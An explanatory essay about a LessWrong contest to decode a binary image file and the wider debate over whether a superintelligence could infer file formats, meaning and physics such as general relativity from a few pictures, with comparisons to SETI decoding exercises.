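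Mateon1 criticized the data as "way too human". The setter had stretched an 8-bit picture to 24 bits and added uniformly distributed noise, and the square blocks left by JPEG compression were still visible. Readings from a phone's motion sensor, recorded while someone walked around the house, would have had natural noise and perhaps some physics worth modelling. anonymousaisafety agreed that the noise should have lowered values as well as raised them, but defended its uniform distribution as typical of the electronics that convert a sensor's voltage into numbers.

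anonymousaisafety had in fact built something closer to Mateon1's suggestion: a simulated stream of readings from many different sensors, with whole numbers of 6, 12, 24 and 36 bits and unusual floats of 30 and 60 bits packed into each frame. It would have been a much better test of the sceptics' argument. But any large file that was not a picture had seemed impossible to approach, so anonymousaisafety kept the transmission format and put a photograph in it instead.

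## What the solution shows about inference from little data

When DaemonicSigil, the organiser, published the generator's code, the accompanying verdict counted the readers' fast solution as a point for the power of intelligence to unravel "weird-but-structured data". That conclusion is fair but limited, because people in the June dispute had been arguing about three different questions: whether readers can decode a file made to be decoded, whether they can decode an arbitrary file whose layout nobody planned with strangers in mind, and whether anyone could infer physics from a few images, even if they were already decoded.

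After a weekend's work, anonymousaisafety, the leading sceptic, had already concluded that the answer to the first question was yes, since a sender can make a message readable while assuming very little about the receiver. The contest file was close to this easy case because it used a standard format. harfe's success therefore confirmed something anonymousaisafety already accepted, and the disagreement was about the other two questions.

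### Too many formats to try

The sceptic mainly argued that "try every resolution and keep the picture that looks reasonable" is a short instruction in English but may take more computing time than anyone has. Suppose each pixel takes 64 bits, and the solver does not know how those bits are split into channels, such as red, green and blue. Splitting them into three channels means placing two dividers in the 63 gaps between bits, which gives 63 × 62 / 2 = 1,953 possibilities. Four channels give 39,711 and five give 595,665. Over every possible number of channels, the total is 2⁶³, or about nine quintillion. The pixel might also not take 64 bits, and the file might begin with a header of unknown length.

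One optimist replied that a solver could start with the likely formats, since hardly anyone would use 2 bits for red, 54 for green and 5 for blue. anonymousaisafety agreed that a superintelligence would work this way, but thought it would give up if none of the usual formats fitted. The optimist was not sure that the likely formats would cover enough cases either. The closest comparison available was passwords, and the 200 most common make up only a little over 4% of those in use.

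A better reply was that a solver can use the data to guide the search. In most pictures, each pixel resembles the one below it. If the picture is M pixels wide, those two pixels are M places apart in the file, so a solver can try different values of M and see which makes the differences smallest. A 1,280 by 720 picture has 921,600 pixels, a number with only 117 divisors, so a computer can test every possible width in moments. A solver can find the number of channels in much the same way. With five channels, values five places apart are more alike than values one or two places apart.

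The two solved puzzles support this reply. Readers of the contest file lined up the rows and saw from the columns where the sign and exponent were, without listing all the possible layouts. Mateon1 saw the bismuth crystal while every group of bits was still misaligned by one position. The figure of 2⁶³ matters only if a wrong guess gives no hint of how to improve it. That is true of encrypted data and nearly true of well-compressed data, but not of a plain table of measurements.

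Much real data is not a plain table, though. Most pictures on the internet are compressed, and video files usually store the changes between frames. Professional cameras often save data in undocumented formats that differ between models, and some manufacturers encrypt parts of the data. faul_sname accepted some of this, saying that a common video format such as H.264 might be harder to work out than all the other steps combined.

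anonymousaisafety also argued that no test of plausibility could pick out the correct reading. A picture and its mirror image get the same score when a solver compares neighbouring pixels. If the score is a 64-bit number, it can take at most 2⁶⁴ values, while a file of 2,764,800 bytes could contain any of 2²²'¹¹⁸'⁴⁰⁰ bit patterns, so enormous numbers of pictures must share a score. The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than it seems to. A solver only has to compare different readings of one file, and a reading that ties with the correct one may be nearly as useful. Someone who recovers the mirror image of an apple has lost only the difference between left and right.

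### Structure without meaning

A stronger objection is that solvers can understand a file's structure completely and still not know what it is about. anonymousaisafety's example was a megabyte of telemetry, the readings a machine sends out about its own condition. If the same four bytes in every 20-byte record change only slightly from one record to the next, a compressor can save space by storing just the changes. But the four bytes could be a whole number, a float, or two readings from redundant sensors. If they are the raw output of a thermocouple, a kind of electrical thermometer, nobody can convert them to degrees without the conversion table for that type of thermocouple, which is not in the file.

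faul_sname proposed an extreme case to pin down the distinction, a file of 1,209,600 zero bytes that records the pressure at the Hubble Space Telescope once a second for two weeks. A reader could describe this file perfectly in one line without learning that it had anything to do with pressure. The reverse is possible too. As anonymousaisafety pointed out, people who play video games know exactly what a saved game is for, though few of them could interpret its bytes.

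Receiving more data can help a reader get from structure to meaning, because new data can count against any hypothesis that predicts something different. In Yudkowsky's story, the second grid eliminates the cellular automata even though nobody on Earth has done an experiment on the senders' world. It therefore goes too far to say, as anonymousaisafety did, that more data is not enough in general because someone who only receives data can invent any number of hypotheses and cannot arrange the observations that would rule them out. But more data cannot help where two hypotheses predict the same bytes, as when one reader takes a number to be a pressure in kilopascals and another takes it to be in some other unit.

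Engineers who reverse-engineer file formats get round this by interacting with the system. They type a known date or name into the program and see which bytes of the saved file change. They also alter a byte, load the file again and hope for an informative error message. If the files come from a camera, they can photograph a white wall or a chequered one. Even then, they may find that a certain byte must always be 203 without knowing why.

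faul_sname's answer was that, in most cases, predicting the next bit of a stream well is the same thing as understanding it. The example was the Hutter Prize, a cash prize for compressing the first gigabyte of Wikipedia. One of the best programs has a dictionary of English words, gives the 80 most important ones a single byte each, and has special rules for capital letters. faul_sname would have been very surprised if a much better program turned out to contain fewer rules about English. This is good evidence that knowledge helps compression, but the knowledge in question is still about structure. A program can store the word "apple" in two bytes without any information about fruit.

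faul_sname also gave an exception. Take a secret password, add the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to it, and compute the SHA-1 hash of each result. Someone who knew this recipe but not the password would understand a good deal about the stream and still be unable to predict a single bit.

The contest could not test whether finding a message's structure reveals its meaning, because its numbers did not refer to anything. The bismuth puzzle was based on a real object, but the solvers identified it using what they already knew about our world, which an alien reader could not have done.

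### Searching for a short program

Even a solver with a clean picture needs a way to find a program that explains it. In June, faul_sname had suggested that a patient alien could try about a million simple ideas for what a grid of numbers might represent, one of which would be a view of shapes in three-dimensional space. The alien could then write a ray tracer, a program that draws a scene by following rays of light, and adjust the shapes until the result looked like the picture.

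A sceptic calculated how far blind search would get. Very compact ray tracers take up about 64 bytes, and 64 bytes can be arranged in 2⁵¹² ways, or roughly 10¹⁵⁴. If every atom in the universe tested one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, they would test about 3 × 10¹⁰⁷ programs, enough to cover all those of up to 44.6 bytes. With only the atoms of the Milky Way, a hundred years and a more realistic time for each test, the limit is about 30 bytes. The solver also has to describe the scene, so a tiny ray tracer alone is not enough.

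The reply to this was that a solver can favour mathematically simple or elegant ideas instead of searching through raw bytes. Once the data form a two-dimensional grid, it takes only a little more reasoning to consider a projection from three dimensions. faul_sname added that a ray tracer needs geometry and algebra but no physics, and pointed to one written in 35 lines of JavaScript. The sceptic still doubted that the alien would think of a ray tracer, arguing that humans had them because they had already learned physics from vastly more evidence than one picture.

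The contest provides evidence that the limit on blind search is a poor guide to what a thinking solver can do. harfe's program is roughly 500 characters long, more than ten times as long as any program that blind search could reach using all the atoms in the universe. But harfe shared a great deal with the organiser, including a number format, a stock of arithmetic operations and a sense of what a hobbyist's program looks like. Solvers with the same background have posted no solution to *Challenge*, so a program's length seems to matter less than whether solvers can check partial guesses.

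### Decoding exercises by astronomers and artists

Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have tried similar experiments. In 2016, René Heller, an astrophysicist at the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research, posted a long string of 0s and 1s online as the SETI Decrypt Challenge. In its premise, a telescope detects pulses that carry a message from a fixed source beyond the solar system. Within a month, Heller received more than 300 replies, 66 of them correct. About half of the successful solvers had worked independently, and the rest had help from public discussion. Heller wrote the message for strangers to read, so the results add evidence on the first question, from many more solvers than the LessWrong contest had.

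A later project called A Sign in Space dealt more directly with the problem of meaning. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* explains that an artist, a programmer and a scientist created an imaginary alien signal to test whether people on Earth could understand it. Volunteers extracted the message from the signal in ten days, but decoding it took about a year, and people still debate what it means. This matches the order of difficulty anonymousaisafety would have expected, even though the senders were human.

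*Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) describes how Hector Zenil and colleagues automated the first steps of decoding, working out how many dimensions a message has and how large each one is. Their program arranges the bits in every possible way and checks, among other things, how much lossless image compression shrinks each arrangement. A correct arrangement should bring related bits together, forming regular patterns that compress better than random ones.

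The best-known example of such a message is the one the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974. It has 1,679 bits and shows a person, the DNA double helix, the solar system and the telescope. Since 1,679 is 23 × 73 and both factors are prime, there are only two rectangles to try. Zenil's method generalises the optimists' test for the width of a picture and does not depend on the message having such a helpful length. It can recover the grid, but recognising the figure in it as a person is a separate task.

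### General relativity from a falling apple

This leaves the question that started the June dispute, which a computational physicist who writes as titotal took up in April 2023 in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* In the post, titotal sets aside the encoding problem by assuming that the superintelligence can see the pictures, and reads Yudkowsky's passage as a claim about deduction. On this reading, three frames of a falling apple should make Newton's theory of gravity highly probable, and a single frame each of an apple and some grass should make general relativity fairly probable. This claim is stronger than the one in the story, where general relativity only has to be a hypothesis worth considering.

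titotal agreed that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, some disappear on one side and others appear on the opposite side. From this a superintelligence could infer a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would introduce acceleration. After that the returns diminish quickly, because the two-thousandth frame of a falling apple contains almost nothing that the first twenty did not.

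The obstacle is that Newton's law says masses attract each other, and no webcam can see apples doing that. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

If the gravitational attraction between them were the only force acting, each apple would move a little over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the force of that attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially made balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

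The webcam shows that everything accelerates downwards at the same rate. This could be because the ground pushes or pulls on all objects equally, or because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To explain the motion by attraction between masses, the superintelligence has to imagine an object outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it, with a centre millions of times further away. It also has no evidence that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because gravity changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall near the Earth's surface.

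General relativity is even harder to distinguish from its rivals. Two classic pieces of evidence for it were a discrepancy of roughly 40 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds as it passes the Sun. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. titotal then revealed that both pictures in the post were computer graphics made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

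The best reply came from a commenter who did not defend the three frames at all. Newton's theory and general relativity both predict the inverse-square law to a very good approximation, so observing that law would not favour either. Evidence from Mercury is needed only if Newton's theory starts well ahead, and the commenter doubted that it did. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

Rμν − ½Rgμν + Λgμν = κTμν.

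The left side describes the curvature of spacetime and the right side describes the matter and energy in it. To a mind that knew the geometry of curved spaces as well as we know that of flat ones, this might be about as simple as Newton's law. titotal objected that Newton's theory takes far less code to simulate, and that for an apple in a room one would skip both theories and write in a constant downward force. The commenter answered that this confuses a law that is easy to calculate with one that is simple to state. Solomonoff induction gives more weight to shorter descriptions and ignores running time.

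That distinction supports Yudkowsky's original wording, but not titotal's stronger version. titotal conceded that general relativity was the simplest account of everything Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and special relativity. But a mind with three frames would know neither, and a constant downward force is simpler to state than general relativity and takes less computation.

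Other replies considered the amount of data. One commenter guessed that general relativity or quantum theory would take less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images contain megabytes. Another pointed out that the laws would be only a short part of a hypothesis that predicted the actual pixels. The hypothesis would also have to specify that there is a camera on a planet of a certain size and that the planet has apples. An ideal reasoner might prefer more complicated laws if they made this description shorter. The first commenter thought a megabyte might be enough for the description.

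Nobody in the exchange measured how much of the information in a picture is relevant to the laws of physics, and the total number of bits is a bad estimate. titotal illustrated this with a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on. The bismuth file is a more practical example, because a large share of it is random noise.

A commenter who had worked on an earlier decoding puzzle thought that real photographs might contain more information about physics than titotal's graphics, for example in the spectrum of the light. In reply to similar suggestions, titotal said that a webcam records only three colour intensities at each point, too few to reconstruct a spectrum. Another commenter mentioned how much astronomers learn about distant planets from a slight dimming of their stars. titotal answered that astronomers can do this because experiments on Earth had already taught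 them the physics.

titotal returned to experiments in a 2024 comment on an animated version of *That Alien Message*, calling it a fun story but a bad analogy for the risk from AI. The humans in it have a whole universe to compute with and can do real physical experiments, whereas an AI has only the computers that people give it.

### Language models as solvers

No one seems to have published results from running a language model on the contest file or the puzzles that followed it. The contest file would no longer be a good test, because harfe's program and the organiser's code have been publicly available online since 2022, and a model that reproduced the file might have been trained on them.

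A commenter under titotal's post asked GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to imagine that it was a Bayesian superintelligence with no knowledge of physics, watching through a webcam as an apple fell. GPT-4 proposed a universal force that attracts objects with mass towards the centre of the Earth, and then the conservation of energy. It was repeating physics it had learned in training, since it had no video to watch and could not have learned about the centre of the Earth from one.

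kman's file, which has no posted solution, would make a better test. For physics, Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Such a system would be spared the answer, but it would start with Maxwell's equations, special relativity and the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, none of which it could have got from three frames of an apple.
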